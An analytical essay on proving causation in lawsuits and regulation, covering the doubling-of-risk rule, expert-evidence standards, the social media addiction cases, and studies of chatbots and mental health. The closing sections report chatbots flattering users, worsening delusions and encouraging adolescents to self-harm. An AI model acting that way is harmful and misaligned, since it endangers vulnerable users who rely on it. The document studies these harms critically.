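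Courts rarely have such data. Dawid and Musio describe a case in which more than 3,000 women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court found that they had not established general causation for doses of 10 to 40 mg, but was willing to consider it for 80 mg. It also found no proof of specific causation in the test cases. Sanders and colleagues describe a plaintiff, loosely based on one of these women, who was overweight and had high blood pressure and a diabetic parent. Each of these facts makes another explanation more plausible, but none rules out Lipitor. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the best analysis puts the probability between 40% and 80%.

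### Susceptible groups and biased estimates

A relative risk is also an average, so it may not accurately describe anyone in the study. Tortini's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence on Relative Risk Greater Than Two* (2015), a post on Schachtman Law's blog, quotes a passage from the third edition of the *Reference Manual* that cites an article by Shpilberg and colleagues on this point. A relative risk of 1.5 could mean that everyone's risk rises by half, or that the risk is five times as high for 10% of people and only 1.1 times as high for the rest. In the second case, the excess fraction is 80% for the susceptible people and 9% for everyone else. A court that applied the average figure of 33% to every plaintiff would greatly understate the claims of the susceptible group and overstate everyone else's.

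The average also depends on who is in the study. Greenland and Robins give the example of the gene for phenylketonuria, which leads to severe intellectual disability only in people who eat enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. If everyone ate little phenylalanine, the gene would appear almost harmless. A relative risk measured among adult chatbot users may be equally misleading about teenagers.

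All of this assumes the study measured the relative risk correctly. Richard Doll, who worked on the 1950s smoking studies, and the epidemiologist Richard Peto warned that relative risks between 1 and 2 are extremely hard to interpret because biases in a study could produce them, according to Tortini (2022). Suppose lonely people are four times as likely as others to have a suicidal crisis, and 40% of chatbot users are lonely, compared with 20% of non-users. A study that ignored loneliness would find a relative risk of about 1.4 even if the chatbot had no effect. Doll accepted that researchers can show a relative risk below 2 is causal, but said this often takes massive amounts of data, randomization and support from experiments.

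Because of bias, a small relative risk may not reflect any harm. But if the harm is real, the exposure may have affected many more people than one would estimate from the excess fraction, which is Greenland's objection.

### The case for keeping the rule

Defenders of the rule reply that anyone who alleges hastening should have to prove it. In another post, *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), Tortini attacks the American Law Institute's example, a 2001 paper by the neurologist Brad Racette, which concluded that welding brings on Parkinson's disease earlier. Racette found that 15 welders with the disease had developed it at a younger age than other patients. But working welders tend to be younger than the average Parkinson's patient, so their cases will tend to appear at younger ages even if welding is harmless. The difference disappeared when Racette compared the welders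 with patients of the same age. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman illustrates the mistake by comparing nursery school pupils with military commandos. The pupils who die are on average much younger than the commandos who die, but that doesn't make nursery school more dangerous. A 2012 review of the research found no association between welding and Parkinson's disease.

The example supports the demand for evidence. Tortini also says that studies can detect hastening if they record when people fall ill as well as whether they do. Greenland and Robins agree that researchers with a good comparison group can estimate the average time lost. But the average does not show how many people lost time. If 100 patients lost an average of one year, all of them may have lost a year, or ten may have lost ten years each and the other 90 none. So better studies can measure how much harm an exposure did without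 revealing the probability that it harmed a particular plaintiff.

Tortini makes a similar reply about susceptible groups. A plaintiff who claims to belong to one should have data on that group's risk, and the court can then apply the doubling rule to that figure. Without such data, using the average often helps plaintiffs, who otherwise could not show that the exposure harmed them. Refusing to apply averages to individuals at all would lead to "evidentiary nihilism" whenever group studies were the only evidence. The blog also lists scientists and doctors who have endorsed the rule since 1980, but their endorsements do not answer a mathematical objection.

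The best of these arguments is that courts need a default. The American Law Institute opposes a strict cutoff but accepts reasoning from a doubled risk when there is no more specific evidence about the plaintiff. A plaintiff with a relative risk of 1.5 and no other evidence has shown only that the probability of causation is at least 33%. The plaintiff must prove that it is more than 50%, so a court can fairly reject the claim.

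A relative risk below 2 does not show that the exposure probably did not cause the harm. *Principles and Methods for Evidence-Based Quantification of the Effect of Seat Belt Non-Use*, a guide for expert witnesses, makes this distinction. If 15% of unbelted people and 10% of belted people suffer an injury in similar crashes, the relative risk is 1.5. The guide concludes only that the evidence does not support an opinion that a belt would have prevented a particular person's injury, not that the belt would have made no difference. A regulator would miss this distinction by treating a series of dismissed lawsuits as evidence that a product was safe.

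### Paying in proportion to the probability

The doubling rule also produces abrupt changes in what a company owes. If courts rely only on the relative risk, a company whose product has a relative risk of 1.9 pays nothing. At 2.1 it pays every injured user in full, although about 48% of those cases would have occurred anyway. Under proportional liability, each injured person would receive a share of full damages equal to the probability that the product caused the injury. Greenland and Robins discuss a version that US senator Orrin Hatch proposed in 1984. At a relative risk of 1.5, each person would receive a third of full damages. If there were 15,000 cases, the company would pay the equivalent of full damages for 5,000, the number of extra cases.

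*Statistics in Toxic Tort Causation*, a law journal note from the 1980s, reported that courts had not adopted such proposals, and Sanders and colleagues found in 2021 that most courts still resisted them. Greenland's objection also applies here, because it is unclear what share to pay. In the leukemia example, each soldier should receive 25% of full damages if the radiation harmed six of the 24, and 100% if it harmed them all.

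Shares for different causes can also add up to more than the whole loss. Among the smokers who worked with asbestos in the earlier example, 80% of the cancers would not have occurred without the asbestos, and about 92% would not have occurred without the smoking. If an asbestos company and a tobacco company each paid its full share, a smoker with cancer would receive about 172% of the loss. Greenland and Robins suggest dividing the cases that depend on both causes between the two companies, but they say how to divide them is a legal question that science cannot settle.

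### Counting excess cases

A regulator deciding whether to restrict a product is in the same position as Ann before she takes the aspirin. It needs to know how many people will suffer harm with the product and how many without it, and good group studies can answer that without identifying whose harm the product caused. For many planning and policy questions, Greenland and Robins recommend estimating the excess cases that an exposure produces over a given period:

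excess cases = baseline risk × (RR − 1) × number exposed

The baseline risk is the risk the exposed people would have faced without the product. The formula assumes the association is causal. The two products below are illustrations with invented figures.

| | Widely used product | Rarely used product |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk per year | 10 per 100,000 | 1 per million |
| Relative risk | 1.5 | 5 |
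| Users | 100 million | 1 million |
| Cases expected anyway | 10,000 | 1 |
| Excess cases per year | 5,000 | 4 |
| Excess fraction | 33% | 80% |

The widely used product causes 5,000 extra cases a year, but all 15,000 injured users would lose under a strict doubling rule if they sued. All five injured users of the other product could satisfy the rule, including the one who would have suffered the harm anyway. The widely used product causes more harm partly because it has more users, but it is also more dangerous to each user, despite its lower relative risk. It adds 50 cases per million users, while the rarely used one adds 4.

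The estimate of 5,000 is sensitive to small errors in the relative risk, however. If bias raised the relative risk from a true value of 1.25 to 1.5, the real number of excess cases is 2,500, and if the true value is 1, there are none. An error of 0.25 would hardly change the estimate for the rarely used product, which would fall from 4 extra cases a year to 3.75. A small relative risk multiplied by a very large number of users can produce an alarming total from weak evidence, so a regulator should calculate a range using the lowest and highest relative risks that the evidence supports.

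The number of excess cases also depends on the period studied. Greenland and Robins point out that rabies causes no excess deaths over 120 years, because everyone who caught it would have died by then anyway. If a product mainly makes harm happen sooner, the average number of healthy years lost is a better measure than the number of cases.

Susceptible groups make a regulator's job easier in one respect. Suppose the relative risk of the widely used product is 5 for 10% of its users and 1.1 for the rest, and both groups have the same baseline risk. The 10 million susceptible users then account for 4,000 of about 4,900 excess cases. If the regulator can find out what makes them susceptible, it can require protections for them and leave the product unchanged for the other 90 million.

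A regulator needs to take similar care with a product that helps some people and harms others. The chatbot that prevented 30 crises and caused 40 has an excess of only 10, so a ban would avoid a net 10 crises. If the developer could stop the behavior that causes the 40 without losing whatever prevents the 30, it would avoid all 40.

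## How courts move from a statistical association to a cause

The calculations so far have assumed that the exposure causes the difference between users and non-users, which no formula can establish. In a lawsuit, a judge decides which expert witnesses may testify about causation, and a jury then decides whom to believe. If the judge excludes every expert who would testify that a product can cause the harm, the plaintiff has no evidence of general causation and the case usually ends without a trial.

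### What an expert must show the judge

For most of the twentieth century, many US courts admitted scientific testimony if experts in the field generally accepted its method. The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a Bendectin case that it sent back to the Ninth Circuit. Judges must now check for themselves that the testimony is relevant and its reasoning reliable. The Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it. It told judges to examine the expert's method and leave the conclusion to the jury.

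An expert's method and conclusion are hard to assess separately, because an expert can cite respectable studies and still draw a conclusion they do not support. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer after years of repairing transformers whose cooling fluid contained PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals. His experts relied partly on experiments in which infant mice developed tumors after injections of massive doses of PCBs. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude these experts because there was "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered." The Court also told appeals courts to defer to trial judges on such decisions, so two judges may reach different decisions about the same expert and an appeals court may uphold both.

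Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains these requirements. Under an amendment that took effect in December 2023, the side offering an expert must show the judge that the testimony "more likely than not" meets them. The drafting committee explained that many judges had wrongly left these questions to juries. A plaintiff in federal court therefore has to meet the preponderance standard twice, first to persuade the judge that the expert's reasoning is reliable and then to persuade the jury that the product caused the harm. Some states have more lenient rules.

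### Bradford Hill's nine considerations

Experts who argue that an association is causal often rely on a 1965 lecture by Austin Bradford Hill. Hill assumed researchers had already found a clear association that chance was unlikely to explain, and listed nine things to consider before calling it causal.

| Consideration | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Strength | How much higher is the risk among exposed people? |
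| Consistency | Do different researchers find the association in different populations? |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular harm? |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? |
| Plausibility | Could a known mechanism produce the harm? |
| Coherence | Does a causal explanation fit the other known facts about the harm? |
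| Experiment | Does the harm become rarer when people remove the exposure? |
| Analogy | Does a similar exposure cause a similar harm? |

Of Bradford Hill's nine criteria for judging whether an association is causal, only temporality is necessary, since a cause cannot come after its effect. Smoking, for example, fails the test of specificity because it causes many diseases, yet it is still a cause of each. Hill wrote that none of the nine could provide indisputable evidence for or against a cause. He gave them no weights and set no passing score, so two competent experts can apply them to the same studies and disagree.

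The answer to some of Hill's nine questions can be yes even when an association isn't causal. If loneliness alone explained an association between chatbot use and suicidal crises, studies in ten countries could still all find it (consistency), and the heaviest users could still have the most crises (a gradient). An experiment would be more informative, because in that case taking the chatbot away would not reduce the number of crises. Hill's list also doesn't help establish specific causation, which is whether chatbot use caused a particular person's crisis, because all nine questions are about groups.

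### Weighing studies one at a time or together

In *Joiner*, the courts examined four population studies one at a time. Researchers in the first study found lung cancer deaths but declined to attribute them to PCBs. The second study found an increase that was not statistically significant. The third concerned workers exposed to mineral oil and did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also been exposed to other possible carcinogens. No single study supported the experts' conclusion, and the Supreme Court accepted that the four together did not either. Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed with this part of the decision. He saw nothing unscientific in weighing all the evidence together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses cancer risks.

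The federal appeals court for the First Circuit sided with Stevens in *Milward v. Acuity* (2011). Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, blamed the solvent benzene for his rare leukemia. Scientists already accepted that benzene causes the broader family of leukemias to which his belonged, but his type was so rare that a study large enough to give a statistically significant result was hardly feasible. Milward's expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, combined several kinds of evidence: the common origin of these leukemias, the damage benzene does to chromosomes, its effect on an enzyme that repairs DNA strands, and population studies that were suggestive but inconclusive. The trial judge found each kind inadequate and excluded Smith's testimony. The appeals court reversed because Smith had asked which explanation best fit all the evidence and had never claimed that any one kind was proof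 by itself. Milward still lost, because the courts later excluded the expert who would have testified that benzene caused his own illness.

Suppose the odds that a product is harmful start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Researchers then make three independent findings, each twice as likely if the product is harmful as if it is not. Any one finding alone raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%, while all three together raise them to 8 to 4, or 67%. A judge who excluded each finding because it did not raise the probability above 50% on its own would reject a claim that is probably true.

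But the findings have to be independent. If all three come from surveys that ignored loneliness, they are close to being one finding reported three times, and the probability stays near 33%. Combining evidence therefore works best when the pieces have different weaknesses, as Smith's did. However, an expert's overall judgment is harder to check than a single study, so a judge may struggle to tell careful weighing from a guess.

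### Why some kinds of evidence count for more

Courts usually give the most weight to studies of people, because these measure the harm in question at doses people receive. Randomized trials rank highest, followed by studies that track exposed and unexposed people over time. Cross-sectional studies, which measure exposure and harm at the same time, are weaker because they often cannot show which came first.

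Researchers can control exposure much better in animals than in people, but animals may react differently and often receive far higher doses. Courts are therefore more receptive to animal experiments when human studies are lacking than when good human studies find no effect. Evidence of a mechanism, such as Smith's on chromosomes, can make a weak association more believable, but many plausible mechanisms turn out to do no measurable harm in people. The latest edition of the judges' reference manual advises courts to look for the same biases in molecular and genetic studies as in other population research, according to the law firm Dechert.

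Case reports, in which a doctor describes a patient who fell ill after an exposure, rank last as evidence of causation. They have no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway. They are more persuasive when the harm appears within minutes and returns on a second exposure, or when the disease is almost unknown without the exposure, as with the cancers that DES caused. Depression and suicidal crises don't usually fit either pattern.

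The ranking is a starting point, because a careful animal experiment can be stronger evidence than a badly designed survey. Green and colleagues say in their chapter for judges that there are no universal rules for reconciling conflicting animal and human studies.

### Ten of eleven experts in California

The nearest digital precedent for chatbots is a group of several thousand lawsuits against the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The plaintiffs say the companies designed these platforms to be addictive and harmed children's mental health. As with chatbots, the harms are common and have many possible causes, and much of the evidence is observational.

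In September 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, admitted ten of eleven experts the plaintiffs had offered on general causation. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) explains that California judges exclude expert opinions that are speculative, rest on material experts cannot reasonably use, or are not supported by the material they rest on. Judges may not choose between competing experts.

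In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed diesel exhaust for the death of his father, a railroad worker, from non-Hodgkin lymphoma. His expert, Salmon, calculated that exposure like the father's would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers of all kinds per million people, and concluded that the exhaust had probably contributed to the lymphoma. The trial judge excluded Salmon's testimony because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that particular cancer. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert does not need a published study that states the same conclusion. It also let Salmon disagree with the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which had not found such a link.

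*Garner* is a lenient decision. About 2% of Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma, so even if all the extra cancers Salmon estimated were of that type, the relative risk would be below 1.2, far short of the doubling that some courts require. But the court decided only that a jury could hear Salmon's testimony, not that he was right.

The companies relied on *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), about whether a diabetes drug could cause heart failure. The plaintiffs' expert had a large randomized trial, the kind of study courts rank highest, that found a statistically significant increase in hospital stays for heart failure. However, the researchers had tested many outcomes and warned that this result might be a false positive and needed confirmation. Testing many outcomes in one trial carries the same risk of chance findings as running many studies. Later observational studies found no association,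 but the expert did not take them into account. He did use animal studies that he admitted he was not qualified to analyze. The courts excluded his testimony after finding flaws in how he applied six of Hill's nine considerations.

Kuhl thought the social media experts were more like Salmon. They had reviewed many studies with several designs, and she found no comparable flaws in their use of Hill's list. The psychologist Jean Twenge, for example, cited trends over time, surveys, studies that followed teenagers, and experiments. In the experiments, people randomly assigned to cut down on social media for two weeks or more became less lonely and depressed. Because these designs have different weaknesses, combining them is more reasonable than adding up similar surveys.

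Kuhl excluded only one expert, Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who harm themselves. Rubaek had long clinical experience and had sat on an expert panel for Meta. But she had not systematically reviewed the research, and Kuhl held that treating patients had not given her a reliable method for deciding what notifications or beauty filters do to teenagers in general. A doctor who has treated several patients with delusions after heavy chatbot use could face the same objection. Kuhl also barred all the experts from testifying about what the companies intended, according to *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (Mekelburg, 2025).

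The companies had useful evidence for cross-examination, and Kuhl ruled that they could put it to the witnesses at trial. A 2024 National Academies report had concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The neuroscientist Eva Telzer, one of the ten, had co-written a 2025 paper that called the associations between social media use and well-being "inconclusive."

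They also objected that the experts had lumped together different harms and platforms. In 2023, a federal judge in New York excluded experts in litigation over the painkiller acetaminophen partly because they had analyzed autism and ADHD together with other disorders. Kuhl distinguished that case because its plaintiffs sought compensation for two specific conditions, whereas the young people suing the platforms alleged a wide range of emotional harm.

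### Separating design from content

Section 230, a federal law, protects online companies from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiffs blamed features such as endless scrolling and notifications. The companies replied that no expert could separate the effect of a feature from the effect of the posts it delivers. The psychiatrist Kara Bagot, another of the ten, could not name a study in which two groups saw the same posts but had different features.

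Kuhl gave a good legal answer, which was that a general causation expert only has to show that the design can cause harm, even if content can cause it too. Juries often have to separate causes, such as when an employee who was going through a divorce blames their depression on being fired.

Her scientific answer is less convincing. She reasoned that if studies find harm without looking at particular content, this "tends to suggest" that content does not matter and design is responsible. But such studies average over all content. If only videos about extreme dieting caused harm, and people who spent longer on the platform saw more of them, a study of hours spent would still find an association. The experiment that Bagot could not name would help settle whether design or content is responsible.

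This problem is different for chatbots because the developer's own model writes the replies. A developer would find it harder to argue that the harmful words came from someone else, but courts may still have to decide whether Section 230 or free-speech law protects the developer.

### The federal rulings, the first verdict and the settlements

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal cases. The first she prepared for trial came from Breathitt County School District in rural Kentucky, which wanted compensation for dealing with students' compulsive use. The companies asked her to end the case without a trial, arguing among other things that Breathitt could not prove causation. She refused in her *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, February 2026). Under Kentucky law, the companies' conduct only had to be a "substantial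 factor" in the harm, not its sole or main cause, and a jury could infer this from circumstantial evidence.

Breathitt's evidence included a 2021 survey in which 19.2% of its sixth graders said they checked social media every couple of minutes, and company records, one of which showed that only 0.15% of young people's Facebook accounts used parental controls. Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could infer that better age checks and parental controls would have reduced compulsive use. The inference is plausible, but no study had measured the effect. At this stage a judge must read the evidence in the plaintiff's favor, so the ruling means Breathitt had met its burden of production but had not yet proved its case.

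The judge had earlier ruled that weak age checks could support the districts' design claims, but endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use could not. She did not require Breathitt to divide its losses neatly between the two groups of features. In the state cases, by contrast, endless scrolling was central to the plaintiffs' argument. An expert may therefore have to tie the same harm to different features in different courts, even though the science is the same.

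She also ruled on experts for both sides. In February she let six testify about disruption and costs in schools, according to Law360's *In re*, a running list of decisions in the litigation. Defendants' experts also need a reliable basis for their testimony, and in March she excluded three opinions from two of the companies' experts and barred testimony that social media is not harmful to children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

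The first jury to decide a personal injury claim sat in Kuhl's court. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, had started using social media at six, according to Hughes's *Legal Challenges Continue Against Social Media Companies* (2026). After a five-week trial, the jury found in March 2026 that Meta's and YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app," according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July. Google, which owns YouTube, appealed within a week of Meta, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

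A New Mexico jury reached a $375 million verdict against Meta the day before the verdict in Kaley's case. The New Mexico case is less useful as a precedent on causation because the state sued under a consumer-protection law and relied partly on investigators who posed as children online and recorded the sexual solicitations they received.

Later cases have produced settlements instead of verdicts. Breathitt settled in May, shortly before trial. Its agreement with Google releases the company from responsibility for future harm to the district's community, according to *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026). In August Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory, which cut short a federal trial. *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the amount at $17 billion, and *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media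 Caused Depression* (Claims Journal, 2026) puts it at up to $18 billion. A second trial in Los Angeles, over two teenagers' claims, reached jury selection. Meta settled first, and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2, according to *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Reuters, 2026).

These sums are weak evidence that social media causes depression. A company may pay to avoid publicity or the risk of a much larger verdict, even if it thinks the scientific evidence supports its position. Kaley's verdict is better evidence of what a jury will accept than of how many young people the platforms have harmed, because the jury considered one person and did not have to estimate a relative risk.

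### Whether judges leave too much to juries

Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) criticizes the federal court for admitting much of the plaintiffs' expert testimony on general causation. It summarizes an article by three lawyers at a firm that represents defendants. The lawyers argue that the court left gaps between the research and the experts' opinions for the jury to consider, the mistake that the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was supposed to correct. They contrast this with recent cases involving the gun maker Sig Sauer and the blood-pressure drug valsartan, in which judges examined the experts' reasoning closely and excluded the experts.

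Kuhl did not have to apply Rule 702, but her ruling shows what worries them. She repeatedly left the companies' criticisms to cross-examination. That seems right for criticisms of an expert's past statements, which mainly affect how far a jury should trust the witness. It is harder to defend when the dispute is whether studies of total use can support opinions about particular features. In *Joiner*, the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine that kind of gap between data and conclusion themselves.

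The plaintiffs' reply comes from a passage in *Garner* that Kuhl quoted, which says the first victims of a new toxic product "should not be barred from having their day in court" just because researchers have not finished studying it. A judge who wrongly excludes an expert may end the case, whereas a defendant facing a wrongly admitted expert can still cross-examine, call its own experts and appeal, although the prospect of a large verdict may push it to settle first.

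The argument about early victims is weaker for social media than it was for diesel exhaust and lymphoma, on which few studies existed. Researchers have studied social media and teenagers for years, but they disagree. The argument is stronger for chatbots, which researchers have had far less time to study. Even so, *Garner* requires an expert to have a sound basis for an opinion when no study has reached the same conclusion. A chatbot plaintiff in federal court would also have to persuade the judge under the stricter wording of Rule 702. Regulators do not have to follow that rule, and many can act on weaker evidence than a court would require.

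## Studies of people who use AI chatbots

A plaintiff who blames a chatbot for a psychiatric illness will usually need studies of people to prove general causation. A judge would ask whether a study compared users with non-users, whether the chatbot use came before the illness, how the researchers measured the amount of use, and whether the illness could have led people to use chatbots more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the mental health evidence as limited, with small samples and a lack of long-term studies. Larger studies have appeared since, but the main ones do not compare how often users and non-users fall ill.

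### Searches of patients' records

Sidse Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Østergaard, researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in more than ten million clinical notes, and found these terms in the notes of 126 patients (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Eleven had worse delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had sought information about self-harm, and five had eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms.

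The 38 cases among 54,000 patients do not give a rate of harm, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots. The notes miss patients who never mentioned them, and nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used one. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania*. He may be right that many more patients have had such problems, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the 38 would have become worse anyway. He accepts that it does not prove a cause and still wants governments to regulate chatbots. Those positions are compatible, but the 38 cases give little guidance on how strict the rules should be.

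Bergson, Vassall and colleagues did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). Among 215,712 mental health patients, they found 28 (0.013%) in whom chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that Vanderbilt clinicians began the search after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. Doctors who suspect a link are more likely to ask about chatbots and write down the answer, which may partly explain a rise in recorded cases.

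Everyone in this study's comparison groups also had psychosis. Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis," 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients who had used AI without apparent harm. The odds ratio is about 7, well above a threshold of 2. This suggests that chatbots may be especially risky early in a psychotic illness, but it does not show whether users develop psychosis more often than non-users. Doctors may also look harder for a trigger in a first episode than in a patient who has had schizophrenia for years.

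Bergson and colleagues judged that a chatbot had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 of the 28 cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. Amplification could still matter in court, because a defendant can be liable for making an illness worse. However, the researchers counted patients as cases only after deciding from doctors' notes that a chatbot had made their illness worse, so the number of cases is not evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis.

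Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering and agreeing with users. The months after the release make up a little over half of the period searched, so cases became more frequent. But chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were growing too, and Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish a cause.

### OpenAI's estimates

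OpenAI has data on far more people than any hospital. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Bergson and colleagues. It also estimated that 0.15% of users, or more than a million people, show "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent," according to the encyclopedia entry *Chatbot psychosis*. For the same number of users, 0.07% is about half a million people.

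Both figures come from OpenAI's own classifiers, which are programs that label conversations. Diel and colleagues note that nobody has independently verified them. When a condition is this rare, even a small error rate matters. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 healthy users, about 70% of the people it flagged would be false alarms (0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points). The classifier would also miss people who hide their symptoms.

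To calculate a relative risk, OpenAI would also need to know how many similar non-users have the same symptoms, but it has no conversations with non-users to classify. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but OpenAI's is about five times as large and measures something different. Their Vanderbilt figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose psychosis a chatbot apparently worsened over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who show signs of illness in one week, whatever the cause.

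### Why an odds ratio of 2.56 is not a doubled risk

Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. They kept 952 responses, 846 of them from people who had used generative AI. They classed 28% of the sample as at elevated risk of psychosis, based on a questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress these cause. The questionnaire is a screening tool, so a high score is not a diagnosis.

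Among people who had used AI, those at elevated risk had higher odds of using it several times a day (odds ratio 2.56), starting six or more conversations a day (2.10) and having used it on the day of the survey (1.70). They were also more likely to see a chatbot as a companion (1.76), friend (2.52), romantic partner (2.62) or therapist (3.08). The paper's abstract lists longer use among the significant differences, but its full results do not support this. The odds ratio for sessions of more than 30 minutes was 1.32, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 2.08, which includes 1.

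The doubling rule compares how often users and non-users become ill, whereas Buck and Maheux's odds ratio of 2.56 compares how common heavy use is in two groups with different symptoms. A plaintiff's lawyer who argued that several of these figures satisfy the rule could reply that an odds ratio is the same in both directions, so heavy users also have 2.56 times the odds of being at elevated risk. That is true, but an odds ratio exaggerates the relative risk when the condition is common, as it is here, and the survey's counts show by how much.

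| Use of generative AI | Elevated risk | Low risk | Share at elevated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 53 | 60 | 46.9% |
| Less often | 188 | 544 | 25.7% |
| Never | 26 | 80 | 24.5% |

The heaviest users were about 1.8 times as likely as less frequent users to be at elevated risk. The doubling rule requires comparing everyone who had used AI with everyone who had not. In those groups, 28.5% and 24.5% were at elevated risk, a ratio of about 1.2. Only 106 people had never used AI, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.8 to 1.6, and the data are compatible with no difference.

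None of these ratios measures the onset of an illness. Each person answered the survey once, so the survey cannot show whether heavy use came before the symptoms. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that the symptoms may lead to use, that use may lead to the symptoms, or that something else may lead to both. The largest odds ratio in the survey, 6.32, is for agreeing that AI provides "facts about how others are working to harm me." People who already believe that others are plotting against them may well agree with that statement even if AI has had no effect on them.

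### Following users over time

Researchers have to survey the same people more than once to find out whether heavy chatbot use or low well-being came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. More intensive use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use. More intensive use at the time of the second survey was significantly associated with lower well-being, but the researchers measured both at the same time, so either could have caused the other.

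The study also lost 63% of its participants. If people who became ill were less likely to answer the second survey, the study would underestimate any harm. Because everyone was a user at the start, it cannot compare users with people who never used a chatbot. It includes 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI, but they chose to stop, perhaps because their lives had improved or because the chatbot had upset them.

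There is also evidence that mental illness can lead people to use chatbots more. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, partly because people wanted company or escape. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, think it equally plausible that vulnerable people use chatbots more and then get worse as a result. In that case, the chatbot would contribute to the harm, but a simple comparison of heavy and light users would exaggerate its effect.

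### Randomized trials

Random assignment solves this problem because illness cannot influence who uses the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with chatbots. The researchers varied how people interacted with the chatbot, for example by text or voice, and measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that every group used a chatbot. The experiment could therefore compare kinds of chatbots, but it could not show whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one.

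In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using software that blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.) A difference remained two weeks after the trial among the 442 people who answered a further survey. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

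A small average increase in loneliness can hide a larger increase in the share of people who are severely lonely. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve, 10% of people would be severely lonely without AI, and AI use raises everyone's score by 0.10 standard deviations. About 11.9% would then be severely lonely, a relative risk of about 1.2, or about 19,000 more severely lonely people per million users.

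The trial is weaker evidence than its random assignment suggests. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may have affected their answers. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. And the trial was far too small to detect a rare illness. If 30 in 100,000 people develop psychosis each year, researchers would have to run about 140 trials of this size and length to expect one new case.

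It also has mixed results on dose. The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but did not vary with daily time spent using AI. Time may be a poor measure of exposure, because one person may spend an hour on recipes and another an hour discussing suicide. The review of adolescent mental health describes a more direct measure, a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Researchers could compare what later happens to such users and to equally distressed users who received better replies.

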